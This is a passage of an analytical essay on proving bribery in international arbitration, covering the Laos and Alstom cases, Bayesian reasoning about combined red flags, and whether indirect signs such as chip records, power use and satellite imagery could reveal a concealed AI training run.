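Baldwin's evidence also hurt him over the slot club. He had paid a consultant, Anousith Thepsimuong, almost $200,000 when he wanted the government to close the club and force ST to negotiate. Half the money left the consultant's account in cash the next day. Baldwin said he had hired the man to lobby the National Assembly, but he could not explain how a parliament would suspend a gambling licence. The club stayed open, but the tribunals still found it more likely than not that officials had received a bribe,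 since a bribe can fail to achieve its purpose.

The payment in 2014 concerned the arbitration itself. Laos wanted Sengkeo to testify and had given her a written promise of immunity. A week later, the investors asked the tribunals to let Baldwin lend her $575,000, and the tribunals refused. Baldwin then arranged for a friend to lend her the money, and she did not appear at the hearing. Baldwin said the government was pressuring her to give false evidence, which would explain her absence without a bribe. The tribunals thought it more likely that she had been paid not to testify.

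### What a lower standard would have changed in Laos

Both tribunals dismissed all the claims and, according to IISD, ordered the investors to pay Laos's legal fees and arbitration costs. A finding of bribery could not have improved that result for Laos. Aceris Law quotes the Lao Holdings tribunal as describing the investors' bad faith as "added reasons" for denying them protection, after it had already rejected their claims. The firm points out that this leaves unclear whether bad faith would have defeated an otherwise good claim.

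A lower standard would still have changed the reasoning. The three findings of probable misconduct all concerned events in 2012 or later, years after the investors had set up the casino. Laos itself argued that bribes paid to make an investment affect jurisdiction, while later bribes affect only whether the investor deserves a remedy. Under a lower standard, if the claims had been valid, the tribunals would have had to decide whether a bribe to stop an audit should bar the investors from compensation for something unrelated.

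The alleged bribe for the original tax agreement could have mattered more, because Laos presented it as part of how the investment began. The agreement limited most of the casino's taxes to $745,000 a year, whatever its profits. An internal email sent three days after the signing recorded that the "tax people" wanted $30,000 to get the approval. Baldwin explained that this meant Sengkeo and those working with her. The money later went through the bank account of Sengkeo's daughter.

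The tribunals called this allegation speculative. They reasoned that consultants often receive success fees and that $30,000 was modest for an agreement worth millions. They also asked why nobody had investigated the daughter. But they did not address the wording of the email when they discussed this payment, and they never said whether a bribe was more likely than not. Under the ordinary standard, a tribunal would have had to decide whether to believe Baldwin's reading. It might have believed him, but the evidence seems stronger than "speculative" implies.

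In Sanum's case the answer could have affected jurisdiction, because the treaty with China covered only assets invested in accordance with the host state's laws. But Laos accepted the tribunals' jurisdiction and asked them to dismiss the claims on the merits.

The investors were already losing when the arbitrators made the three findings of probable bribery, so the arbitrators could say that bribery was likely without taking a claim away from anyone. They might have looked harder for innocent explanations if a billion dollars had depended on the answer. The awards show that these arbitrators saw a difference between the two standards, but they are weaker evidence of what the arbitrators would have found if the lower standard had decided the case.

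### New evidence in Laos

The record in the Laos cases also changed considerably between two hearings. The parties first argued the merits in June 2014 and settled during the hearing. The settlement later broke down and the arbitrations resumed. When another hearing took place in September 2018, the arbitrators knew much more about the payments.

Laos had taken control of the casino in April 2015, which gave it access to the books. The irregularities that BDO found in them supplied the motive for stopping the earlier audit. The parties had also fought a separate arbitration in Singapore, in which Baldwin was cross-examined. The tribunals took his admission about the backpack from a 2015 hearing and part of his account of the slot-club payment from a 2017 hearing. He also explained in the Singapore arbitration how he had found another lender for Sengkeo.

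If the tribunals had ruled in 2014, they would have lacked much of the evidence that persuaded them in 2019. They might have called the $300,000 a suspicious loan and gone no further. This is a guess, because there is no award from 2014 to compare. But the new testimony addressed what the money was for and why anyone needed it that week, and a corruption defence usually fails because evidence on those points is missing.

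The settlement barred both sides from adding evidence if the arbitrations resumed. The tribunals admitted new evidence anyway, and that decision considerably affected their findings. Rules on what evidence a tribunal may consider can matter as much as the standard of proof.

### The same consultants in three countries

The Alstom litigation allows a different comparison because courts in three countries dealt with the same award. The dispute was commercial, and no state was a party. According to Wolters Kluwer's *New developments in France on the Alstom saga*, two companies in the French engineering group Alstom, one registered in France and the other in England, signed three agreements with Alexander Brothers, a Hong Kong consultancy. Alexander Brothers claimed unpaid fees, and Alstom resisted enforcement of the award by alleging that the payments had been used to bribe Chinese officials.

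Alstom was therefore accusing a consultant it had hired. A state that pleads corruption can at least say that its own public was the victim, but if Alstom was right, it had benefited from bribes and would now avoid paying part of their cost. Judges had reason to examine its motives closely, although a company that discovers its agent has been paying bribes may honestly want to stop paying the agent.

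An ICC tribunal in Geneva decided the claim on 29 January 2016. The Paris Court of Appeal (2018) recorded that the arbitrators awarded the consultancy €932,800 under one contract and €624,440 under another, with interest and costs, and rejected its other claims. Several courts then considered the award:

- In November 2016 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed Alstom's request to annul it.
- In May 2019 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because of corruption.
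- The English High Court later left its own enforcement order in place, despite the refusal in Paris.
- In September 2021 France's Court of Cassation overturned the Paris decision.
- In March 2023 the Versailles Court of Appeal, which took over the case, allowed enforcement.

By the time the Paris Court of Appeal (2019) ruled, Alstom was also asking for the return of about €1.8 million that the consultancy had seized in 2016. The sums are small for a case that was litigated for seven years after the award. The case attracted attention because a French court and an English court had reached opposite conclusions about the same payments.

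The arbitrators and judges were answering slightly different questions. The arbitrators had to decide whether Alstom owed the fees. The Swiss judges had to decide whether to annul an award made in Switzerland, and the French and English judges had to decide whether to enforce it in their own countries. *Corruption in International Commercial Arbitration* (2022), an article about English public policy, describes a widely accepted view that courts should interpret the public-policy exception narrowly, because a broad exception would make arbitration slower and less reliable. A judge who takes that view can enforce an award without concluding that the consultant was honest.

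According to Law360's *Alstom Arb. Case Shows 3 Approaches To Corruption Claims*, the main issue in the litigation is how a national court should approach a claim that enforcing the award would violate public policy. A court that mostly accepts the arbitrators' view of the facts will seldom find corruption they missed, while a court that examines the facts itself may find more but also has more chances to get them wrong.

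### Why Paris and Versailles disagreed

The disagreement within France is more informative than the one between France and England. The two French appeal courts reached opposite results, even though both were deciding whether to enforce the same award and both looked for signs of corruption that were serious, precise and concordant.

The Court of Cassation overturned the finding of corruption without objecting to the test. According to a case summary, *FRANCE 29 September 2021 Cassation Alstom*, it agreed that circumstantial evidence of this kind was needed but rejected the Paris court's analysis of it. Rimon Law's *The end of the French Alstom vs ABL saga* explains that the Paris judges had misread the arbitration transcript and so distorted what it said, a mistake that a different standard of proof would not have corrected.

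The Versailles court then went through the eight signs on which Alstom relied, one of which was that the consultancy could not show enough evidence of its services. According to *FRANCE 14 March 2023 CA Versailles Alstom* (2023), the court found no evidence of corruption, and it specifically considered the meetings between the consultancy's representatives and people from the Chinese government. Companies hire lobbyists partly to hold such meetings, so without other evidence, the meetings fit an honest contract about as well as a corrupt one.

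Examining the signs separately is a good way to catch a misquoted transcript. But a sign can be "concordant" only with other signs, so a court that rejects each one in turn may never consider what they would prove together. The Versailles decision established that Alstom had not given the court a good enough reason to refuse enforcement, not that the consultants were honest.

Extra documents did not settle the matter either. The Paris court asked the parties for more evidence in 2018 and found corruption in 2019. The Versailles court later reviewed the same contracts and found none. Additional evidence gives judges more to misread, and it helps only if they read it correctly.

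Karl Hennessee of Airbus said at the 2025 panel reported by Kluwer Arbitration Blog that Swiss and English courts hesitate to act on red flags without clear proof, while the French appeal courts and the Court of Cassation take a more nuanced approach. His explanation fits the early part of the Alstom litigation, when only the Paris court refused to enforce the award. It does not explain why the Court of Cassation overturned that refusal or why Versailles, another French appeal court, allowed enforcement. The Paris court also does not always accept corruption allegations. Wolters Kluwer's *Irreconcilable decisions and corruption allegations in international arbitration* reports that the court upheld an ICC award despite such allegations in KFZO, a more recent case.

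### When arbitrators never heard the allegation

A court may also find corruption because it hears an argument that nobody made to the arbitrators, as the Paris Court of Appeal did in Sorelec. According to Alerion Avocats' *French highest court confirms expansion of judicial review*, the court annulled a partial award connected with the settlement, and with it the final award, which only penalised Libya for not complying with the partial award.

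Libya had not asked the Sorelec arbitrators to look for a bribe, so the case should not be counted as one in which arbitrators examined red flags and missed one. It also provides little evidence of whether they would have reasoned well if they had heard the allegation. The case may still show a weakness in arbitration, because a tribunal that had questioned the one-sided terms might have discovered the problem earlier.

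A later judgment is also only another opinion about the evidence, even when the court has more power than the tribunal. If the litigation in Alstom had stopped in 2019, the Paris ruling would have looked like the discovery of a hidden bribe, but by 2021 it looked like a misreading of a transcript.

Courts also disagree about how much weight to give each other's decisions. *Corruption in International Commercial Arbitration* notes that American courts have enforced awards that courts in Egypt and Mexico had set aside, while one American appeal court refused to enforce an award set aside in Nigeria. When several courts rule in succession, each may have examined the evidence itself, or one may have examined it and later judges accepted its findings for procedural reasons.

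### How often tribunals find corruption

A handful of cases cannot show how tribunals usually decide, so it would help to know how often parties allege corruption and how often those allegations succeed. As a starting point, UNCTAD (2025) counted 1,401 known treaty cases up to the end of 2024, using public sources that include specialist news services. The count excludes claims based only on a contract or a national law, so it omits World Duty Free, one of the clearest findings of bribery against an investor.

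UNCTAD's total of 1,401 cases doesn't show how many involved corruption. Neither Caprasse and Tecqmenne, with their forty awards, nor Crivellaro, with his 24 cases, was trying to measure a rate. The rate of allegations can't be found by dividing forty by 1,401, which gives just under 3%, because the 1,401 cases include some that ended without an award or were still pending, and the forty awards may not include every one that dealt with corruption.

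A success rate would also depend on what counts as success. In Lao Holdings, the state alleged bribery and won the case. The tribunal found bribery probable, but not proven to the standard it had chosen. A researcher could reasonably record the bribery defence as a failure because the tribunal did not uphold it, or as a partial success because it affected the reasoning. Sanum involved the same payments and two of the same arbitrators, so counting the two cases as independent observations would overstate the amount of evidence.

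Tribunals seem to rarely decide investment cases on an express finding of corruption. This could be because states often make weak allegations, because bribes are hard to prove, or because tribunals prefer to decide on other grounds when they can. The Laos awards fit the last explanation, since the claims failed on their facts.

Legal costs can also influence what a state asks for. In Metal-Tech, the tribunal found corruption and made Uzbekistan pay its own costs because the state had shared in the wrongdoing. Tribunals awarded Laos its costs even though they thought its officials had probably taken bribes. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but a state with another good defence may gain little by proving that its officials were corrupt.

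### What the published awards leave out

Published awards are an unrepresentative sample of corrupt deals. A bribe reaches a tribunal only if the investor and the state later fall out, somebody brings a claim, and the case does not settle first. An investor whose bribe keeps working has no reason to sue, and when a dispute does arise, the state may stay silent to protect an official still in power. Awards therefore probably overrepresent deals followed by a change of government and underrepresent those in which the payer and the recipient stayed on good terms.

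Confidentiality keeps more cases out of view. Brewster (2024) cites an argument by the legal scholar Cecily Rose that arbitration is poorly suited to corruption because the public has an interest in the allegations but seldom gets to examine them. This particularly affects commercial disputes such as Alstom, which often become public only when one side goes to court. The awards that losing parties challenge may differ from those they pay without a challenge. Researchers who study the court cases will see more hard-fought disputes, where the evidence is likely to be evenly balanced.

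Even a complete collection of awards would not show how accurate the tribunals were. Suppose that states allege bribery in 100 cases and tribunals find it in 30. If 30 of the investors were guilty and the tribunals caught all of them, they made no errors. If 60 were guilty and the tribunals caught only 30, they missed half the bribery. If only 15 were guilty, the tribunals wrongly condemned at least 15 innocent investors. The states' success rate is 30% in all three scenarios, so distinguishing between them would require independent knowledge of who paid bribes.

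Outsiders rarely learn what actually happened, and the cases where they do are not a fair test of accuracy. World Duty Free, for example, rested on a confession. A criminal conviction can confirm a tribunal's suspicion, but prosecutors tend to bring charges where the evidence is strongest. Accuracy matters most in the hardest cases, where there are suspicious payments but no confession, and outsiders are least likely to learn the truth about those.

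## How several weak indicators combine

When nobody confesses, a tribunal often has several weak signs of bribery and no strong one, and arbitrators seldom explain how they combine such signs. The tribunal in Spentex found corruption by "connecting the dots", as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *What to do about corruption allegations* (2019) puts it, but it is not clear from that phrase how much each sign added to the others. Probability theory offers a way to calculate this. Tribunals need not do the calculation, but it makes it easier to see the assumptions behind a finding that five weak signs are convincing together.

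### The odds formula

Odds are the ratio of two probabilities. If a tribunal thinks there is a 10% chance that a company paid a bribe, the odds of bribery are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%. The odds before the tribunal considers a piece of evidence are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable a sign is if the accusation is true than if it is false. If 30% of companies that bribe pay their consultants an abnormal fee, and 10% of honest companies do too, an abnormal fee has a likelihood ratio of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule that connects the three quantities, a form of Bayes' theorem:

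posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the invented example of 1,000 agents, the prior odds of dishonesty were 1 to 19, and close ties to an official had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 4.5 to 19, or a probability of about 19%, the same result as counting the agents.

The prior odds often depend on a base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group. People tend to forget base rates when the evidence looks impressive. In an example from the encyclopedia, a defendant's blood matches a stain, and only 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If there was a 1% chance that the stain was his before the test, the match raises it to about 17%. Someone who ignored the base rate might conclude that the chance is 95%.

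An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs if the signs are independent given each hypothesis. This means that knowing one sign is present does not change the probability of another, either among companies that bribed or among companies that did not. Across all companies, the signs may still tend to occur together, because bribery makes each of them more likely.

### Five red flags in one case

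Suppose a state alleges that a company bribed a minister through a consultant, and the tribunal starts from a probability of 10%. There are five red flags. The consultant's fee was abnormally high, he had no relevant qualifications, he left no record of any work, the money went to an offshore account, and he is the minister's cousin. Suppose also that each red flag is three times as likely under bribery as under innocence. (All these figures are invented.)

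One red flag alone would raise the odds of bribery from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of only 25%. If all five are independent, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. That raises the odds to 243:9, or 27:1, and the probability to about 96%, so several weak signs can together make a strong case. But if the five red flags amount to only three independent facts, the combined ratio is 27 and the probability falls to 75%. If they amount to two, it falls to 50%.

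The tribunal can treat a missing explanation in the same way. Suppose it has settled on three independent facts, and the company then refuses, without giving a reason, to say who could draw money from the account. If a guilty company is four times as likely as an innocent one to refuse, the odds of guilt rise from 3:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%.

| What the tribunal counts | Odds of bribery | Probability | More likely than not? | At least 75%? |
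|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent red flags | 27 to 1 | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| Three independent facts | 3 to 1 | 75% | Yes | Exactly |
| Two independent facts | 1 to 1 | 50% | No | No |
| Three independent facts and the silence | 12 to 1 | 92% | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows describe the same documents. Under the balance-of-probabilities standard, the state wins if those documents contain three separate facts and loses if they contain two.

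The last column uses 75% to represent clear and convincing evidence, although courts do not set a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests 75% to 80%, and *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof* explicitly assumes 75%. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who put the standard at 73.4% on average. The standard deviation was 10.6 percentage points, so answers in the low sixties or mid-eighties were not unusual. Two judges with those thresholds could agree that bribery was 75% likely and still decide the case differently. The judges were attending training conferences and were not a random sample, and arbitrators trained in other legal systems may interpret the standard differently.

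A threshold also implies how much worse it is to find bribery wrongly than to miss it. To minimise the expected harm from mistakes, a tribunal should require odds equal to the harm of a wrong finding divided by the harm of a missed one. A threshold of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, therefore implies that a wrong finding is three times as bad as a missed one, and a threshold of 90% implies that it is nine times as bad.

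### Which signs are separate facts

Lists of red flags make double counting easy. Forensic Risk Alliance's list, for example, has separate entries for inexperienced intermediaries, offshore companies, fees out of line with market prices and missing evidence of services. A single consultant could easily match all four.

His high fee and his lack of qualifications may amount to only one piece of evidence. If the tribunal thinks the fee was too high because someone without qualifications could not have done work worth that much, it has already used his lack of qualifications and should not count it again. If the company paid several times the normal rate for the job, the fee is suspicious whoever received it, and his lack of qualifications may be further evidence. The missing record of work should usually be grouped with these two, because all three suggest that the company was not paying for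 expertise.

An innocent explanation can also produce several signs at once. A company that wants a lobbyist may hire someone with no engineering degree, pay him well for his contacts and receive no written reports. These signs would occur together among honest companies too, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence.

The offshore account is more likely to be a separate fact, since a lobbyist doesn't need one to do his job. It may still reflect tax evasion, which becomes more tempting as the fee grows. The family tie is evidence of something else, a possible route from the consultant to the minister. But it may also explain why the company, which could have been buying access, chose an unqualified man. A cautious tribunal might reduce the five red flags to three facts: money that the work does not explain, an account that his circumstances do not explain, and the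 tie to the minister. The account means little if he lives in the country where he banks, which would leave two facts.

Red flags are often only partly dependent on each other. Suppose that 60% of the honest companies that pay abnormal fees hire someone unqualified, compared with 90% of the bribing companies that pay such fees. Once the tribunal knows about the fee, the lack of qualifications has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. The two signs together have a ratio of 4.5, which is more than the 3 for either sign alone but half of the 9 that simple multiplication gives. When such figures are unavailable, as they nearly always are, *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) would let the decision-maker assess dependent evidence as a group. A tribunal can ask how surprising the whole arrangement with the consultant would be if the company were honest.

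A California jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery after the prosecutor treated related pieces of evidence as independent. Witnesses to the 1964 robbery in Los Angeles had described an interracial couple in a yellow convertible, a bearded man with a moustache and a blonde woman with a ponytail. A mathematician multiplied assumed probabilities for these features and got 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, noting that men with beards often have moustaches too. The individual probabilities also had no reliable source, and even a correct result would have been the chance that a random couple matched the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent.

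### How common the signs are among honest companies

Many lists of red flags come from investigations of known corruption. They show what corrupt deals look like, but a sign that appears in most corrupt deals may appear in most honest ones too. Its likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and finding it should barely change a tribunal's estimate of whether a deal was corrupt.

Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger (2017), in *Corruption in public procurement*, tested 28 red flags on 192 public contracts from eight European Union countries, half of them corrupt or suspected of corruption and half apparently clean. Eighteen of the red flags were significantly associated with corruption. The corrupt contracts had 4.6 red flags on average and the clean ones 1.8, so it was not unusual for an honest contract to have one or two. Many of the red flags also overlapped, and a model with eight of them explained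 the differences between contracts nearly as well as one with fifteen.

Missing information was itself a strong sign of corruption. The researchers could answer 80% of their questions about the clean contracts but only 54% about the corrupt ones. That supports giving some weight to missing information, although a criminal investigation can also make files unavailable. A court ruling or confession supported the suspicion in only 24 of the 96 suspect contracts, and the rest may have attracted suspicion partly because of the red flags. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of suspect and clean contracts, their data cannot show how common corruption is.

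A sign that is rare among honest companies may also be rare among corrupt ones, and corruption itself may be rare. Sally Clark was convicted in England of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had assumed that the deaths were independent, although siblings share genes and surroundings. Even a correct figure would not have shown that she killed them, because mothers very rarely kill two of their babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rough figure of about 1 in 100 million for that, based on the same doubtful assumption of independence, which would make natural deaths the likelier explanation. An appeal court eventually overturned her conviction.

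### Searching until signs appear

A state with a large claim to defeat can keep looking for red flags until it has enough of them. Suppose its lawyers check 20 independent signs, each present in 30% of companies that bribe and 10% of honest ones, and find five. If they tell the tribunal only about those five, the combined ratio seems to be 243. But the company lacks the other 15 signs, and each absence is weak evidence of honesty, because 90% of honest companies lack any given sign, compared with 70% of those that bribe. Counting the absences reduces the combined ratio to about 5.6. From a starting point of 10%, the probability of bribery is then 38%, rather than the 96% implied by the five signs alone.

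A tribunal can guard against selective use of red flags by asking what else the state checked and what it found. The company's lawyers can be just as selective with green flags, so the tribunal should ask them the same question.

Searching many suspects with one test raises a different problem, which experts on DNA evidence have debated. In 2008 American police identified John Puckett through a database of 338,000 genetic profiles. His profile occurred in about 1 in 1.1 million people. A defence expert multiplied that figure by the size of the database and got roughly one in three, which made the match look weak. Statisticians such as Peter Donnelly and David Balding reject this correction. Testing excluded the other people in the database, which slightly strengthens the case against the one who matched. A conviction on such a match alone may still be unsafe, because without other evidence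 any particular person's prior probability of guilt is very low.

That reply is less reassuring for red flags. A DNA test excludes almost everyone who is innocent, but if 10% of honest companies show a red flag, a government that screened 1,000 honest companies would wrongly suspect about 100 of them. Anyone who screens contracts or data centres this way needs a second source of evidence about those it flags.

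### Suspicion and the elements of bribery

Forensic scientists distinguish between showing where a trace came from, showing what somebody did, and showing that the act was a crime. A DNA match can show that a man left blood in a room without showing that he stabbed anyone. Red flags have the same limitation, since a huge fee for no work could be a kickback to the company's own manager rather than a bribe to an official.

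Suppose a tribunal is 95% sure that the fee exceeded the value of the work. If it did, there is a 70% chance that some of the excess went to the minister, and if he received it, a 90% chance that the payment was for his decision. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 60%. That is enough on the balance of probabilities but not under a 75% standard. To reach 75%, the state needs evidence about where the money went, because even complete certainty about the fee would raise the total only to 63%.

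This multiplication leads to a well-known objection to treating legal proof as probability, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised in 1977. If a claim has two independent elements and each is 70% likely, both together are only 49% likely. Yet common-law courts arguably treat a party that has proved each element as having proved its case. One reply is that the court should judge the whole account against all the evidence instead of adding up separate verdicts on its parts. The tribunal in Lao Holdings took a similar approach, applying its standard to the allegation as a whole. For bribery the problem is often smaller, because the elements are seldom independent. If money did reach the minister, it becomes much more likely that it was meant to influence him.

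### Objections to numbers in court

Some judges reject percentages for past events. In the English Court of Appeal's *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the council argued that a court with a closed list of more than two possible causes should give each a probability and see whether one exceeded 50%. Lord Justice Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound" because only future events can have a percentage chance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The burden of proof and competing theories on causation* (2013). Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* quotes his warning against "pseudo-mathematics".

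The usual reply is that a probability can describe how strongly the evidence supports a belief. The company either bribed the minister or did not, but the arbitrators do not know which. Biedermann and Vuille, in *The Decisional Nature of Probability and Plausibility Assessments in Juridical Evidence*, treat the idea of a "true" probability to be discovered as a myth. English judges do not consistently avoid probabilistic language. In a speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2023), the speaker quotes an older judgment that restates the balance of probabilities as odds of at least 51 to 49, and observes that such statements have become increasingly common. Toulson's own test was whether the case for believing in a cause was stronger than the case for not believing in it, which is hard to distinguish from asking whether the cause is more than 50% likely.

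A more practical worry is that numbers impress people too much. Laurence Tribe, an American law professor, argued in 1971 that mathematics could overwhelm the other evidence and lead jurors to see their task as mechanical. The Collins case supports his argument, although explaining the error in that case also required probability theory. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an American case in which a robbery victim rated her certainty about a suspect at seven or eight out of ten. The appeal court held that this was not enough, and a dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the criminal standard "a search for fool's gold". His objection was reasonable, since nobody knows whether her "eight" meant 80%. The safest use of the formula is to test an argument by checking whether the result holds when one counts fewer facts or treats them as weaker evidence.

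Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American evidence scholars, object that courts compare explanations and choose the more plausible one rather than calculate. Lazic replies that the two accounts are compatible, because courts could use probability to compare explanations, just as a machine that sorts numbers could use a particular sorting method. He argues that if judgments of plausibility are consistent, comparing them amounts to comparing posterior odds.

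However, Lazic compares the accuser's explanation only with the one the defence offers, and there may be others. Suppose a tribunal thinks bribery is 30% likely, the company's story 10% likely, and some other explanation, such as a kickback to a manager, 60% likely. Bribery is then three times as likely as the company's story, but it probably did not happen. In Unión Fenosa, for example, the arbitrators disbelieved the company's account of its consultant but preferred a third explanation to bribery.

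The prior odds attract the most criticism, because there is no agreed way to set them. An investor belongs to many groups, including foreign companies in that country, port operators, and companies that a state has accused of bribery, and each group may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Setting a higher prior for companies in one country may also be unfair, because an honest company there can lose on evidence that would not have condemned it elsewhere.

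One way to deal with an uncertain prior is to try a range of values and see whether the result changes. In an American paternity case, State v. Boyd, only 1 unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child genetically. Any prior above about 0.8% then gave a probability of paternity of at least 90%, so the choice of prior hardly mattered. Red flags are seldom that strong. With three independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, a prior of 1% leads to 21%, one of 10% to 75%, and one of 30% to 92%. A tribunal that is persuaded by three such weak signs has implicitly started from a fairly high prior, even if it refuses to state one.

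Even an agreed probability of misconduct may not be enough to support a finding. In a standard philosophical example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 paid. Each spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, but few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against a spectator picked at random. Similarly, if 60% of a country's concession holders had paid bribes, a tribunal that relied on that figure alone would find against every one of them.

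Some defenders of probability answer that the intuition is a prejudice, since courts readily trust eyewitnesses who are often wrong. Others say that such thin evidence should itself make a court suspicious, because a party with a good case could normally produce more. That argument works when the state has failed to investigate, but less well when there was nothing more to find. The legal philosopher Christian Dahlman gives a reason that fits corruption better. A verdict based only on group statistics gives nobody an added incentive to obey the law, because the honest and the dishonest lose alike. If an investor would lose its claim whether or not it bribed the minister, the threat of losing gives it no reason not to.

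## Whether indirect indicators could prove a concealed training run

A bribe can leave little physical evidence, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, as much electricity as a town uses, and cooling equipment. Outsiders can look for all of these, so an international body that enforced a limit on training would begin with more physical evidence than most arbitrators have. It would still struggle to prove a violation, because the evidence mostly shows that somebody has a large computing facility, not what the facility computes.

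### The case for and against

The case for relying on indirect signs is that a violator needs many things at once. Only a few companies can supply the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory those chips use. Sellers keep records, builders clear land, utilities see new demand, and the people who run the machines know something about the work. A state that hid one of these traces would still leave others, and an investigator could combine them as a tribunal combines red flags.

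In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers of checks. Large-scale here means using thousands of high-end chips for several months. Three layers depend on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. But the paper assumes considerable research progress, since a determined state could probably get round the technical layers as they stand. It also treats satellite images and public information only as supplements to the six layers.

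The main argument against such proof is that a company can use the same chips to train a model and to run the finished model for users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as a place that may do either, or run experiments. It also estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably not used for frontier AI. Finding a large AI site is therefore weak evidence of a forbidden training run, and Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to knowing its use "a large leap".

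How much indirect indicators can prove depends on where the run takes place. If a state has promised to declare every large data centre, an undeclared one is suspicious in itself, and signs visible from outside can help prove it exists. If the run takes place in a known data centre, its cooling towers and power lines prove nothing new. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden sites and accounting for known ones as separate tasks, and point out that a verification system is only as strong as the task it does worst.

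### What each sign shows

| Sign | What it shows | Innocent explanation | Does it separate training from serving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips bought than the declared sites hold | Somebody has chips elsewhere | Resale, storage, bad records | No |
| High, steady use of power and cooling | A large continuous load | A smelter, a cryptocurrency mine, a hospital | Rarely |
| Satellite images of cooling units, generators and a substation | Probably a data centre | Ordinary cloud computing | No |
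| New construction | Future capacity and its rough date | A commercial data centre or a factory | No |
| Hiring of AI specialists | Plans for AI development | Permitted research or products | Partly |
| An insider's report | What the chips are doing, if the report is true | A grudge, a misunderstanding, an invention by a rival state | Yes |

Chip records are a good place to start because investigators can use them without first finding a building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the early development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, several years of sales records would be collected from manufacturers and distributors, and investigators could compare the purchases with the chips at declared sites. Using Epoch's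 data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.12 million of the remainder to China, and most of the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

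That ceiling is far too high to rule out a concealed training run, which would need many fewer than a million chips. But it does not show that anyone has hidden a million chips, because a missing owner may be a small firm that nobody has researched. The discrepancy is stronger evidence if it concerns one country and persists after the sellers and buyers have had a chance to correct their records.

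*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts (MW). A load that large is hard to overlook, although aluminium smelters draw similar amounts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s, or other chips with the same computing power, draw roughly 10 MW. Utilities would see a 10 MW load that barely changes between day and night, but paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines can produce the same pattern. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Demand from a model's users might rise and fall over the day while a training run continued through the night, but a site doing both could also have a steady load.

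Satellite images can rule out some of these alternatives. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten found that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual. Smaller sites are harder to identify. In a test they cite, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and a facility with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

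They conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody tries to hide, but they do not rule out that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape detection. Both figures are uncertain. The lower one comes from a single analysis of public material, and intelligence agencies may do better. A detection rate also does not measure how many factories and hospitals the same program would mistake for data centres.

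Whether detection at 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the limit the states agree on. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits on training compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half, 10²⁵ in two weeks and 10²⁷ in four years. Satellite images could therefore help to enforce the highest limit, because exceeding it quickly would require a much larger site. They would be of little help in enforcing the lowest, which 1,000 chips could exceed in about two weeks. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, questions the common assumption that frontier training needs one large, detectable cluster. If that assumption is wrong, the absence of a large site is weaker evidence that no run took place.

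Construction gives early warning, since even the fastest builders take more than a year to turn empty land into a large data centre. Investigators can ask a government what a new site is for before anyone installs a chip. But a data centre suitable for a forbidden training run is equally suitable for serving a chatbot to many customers.

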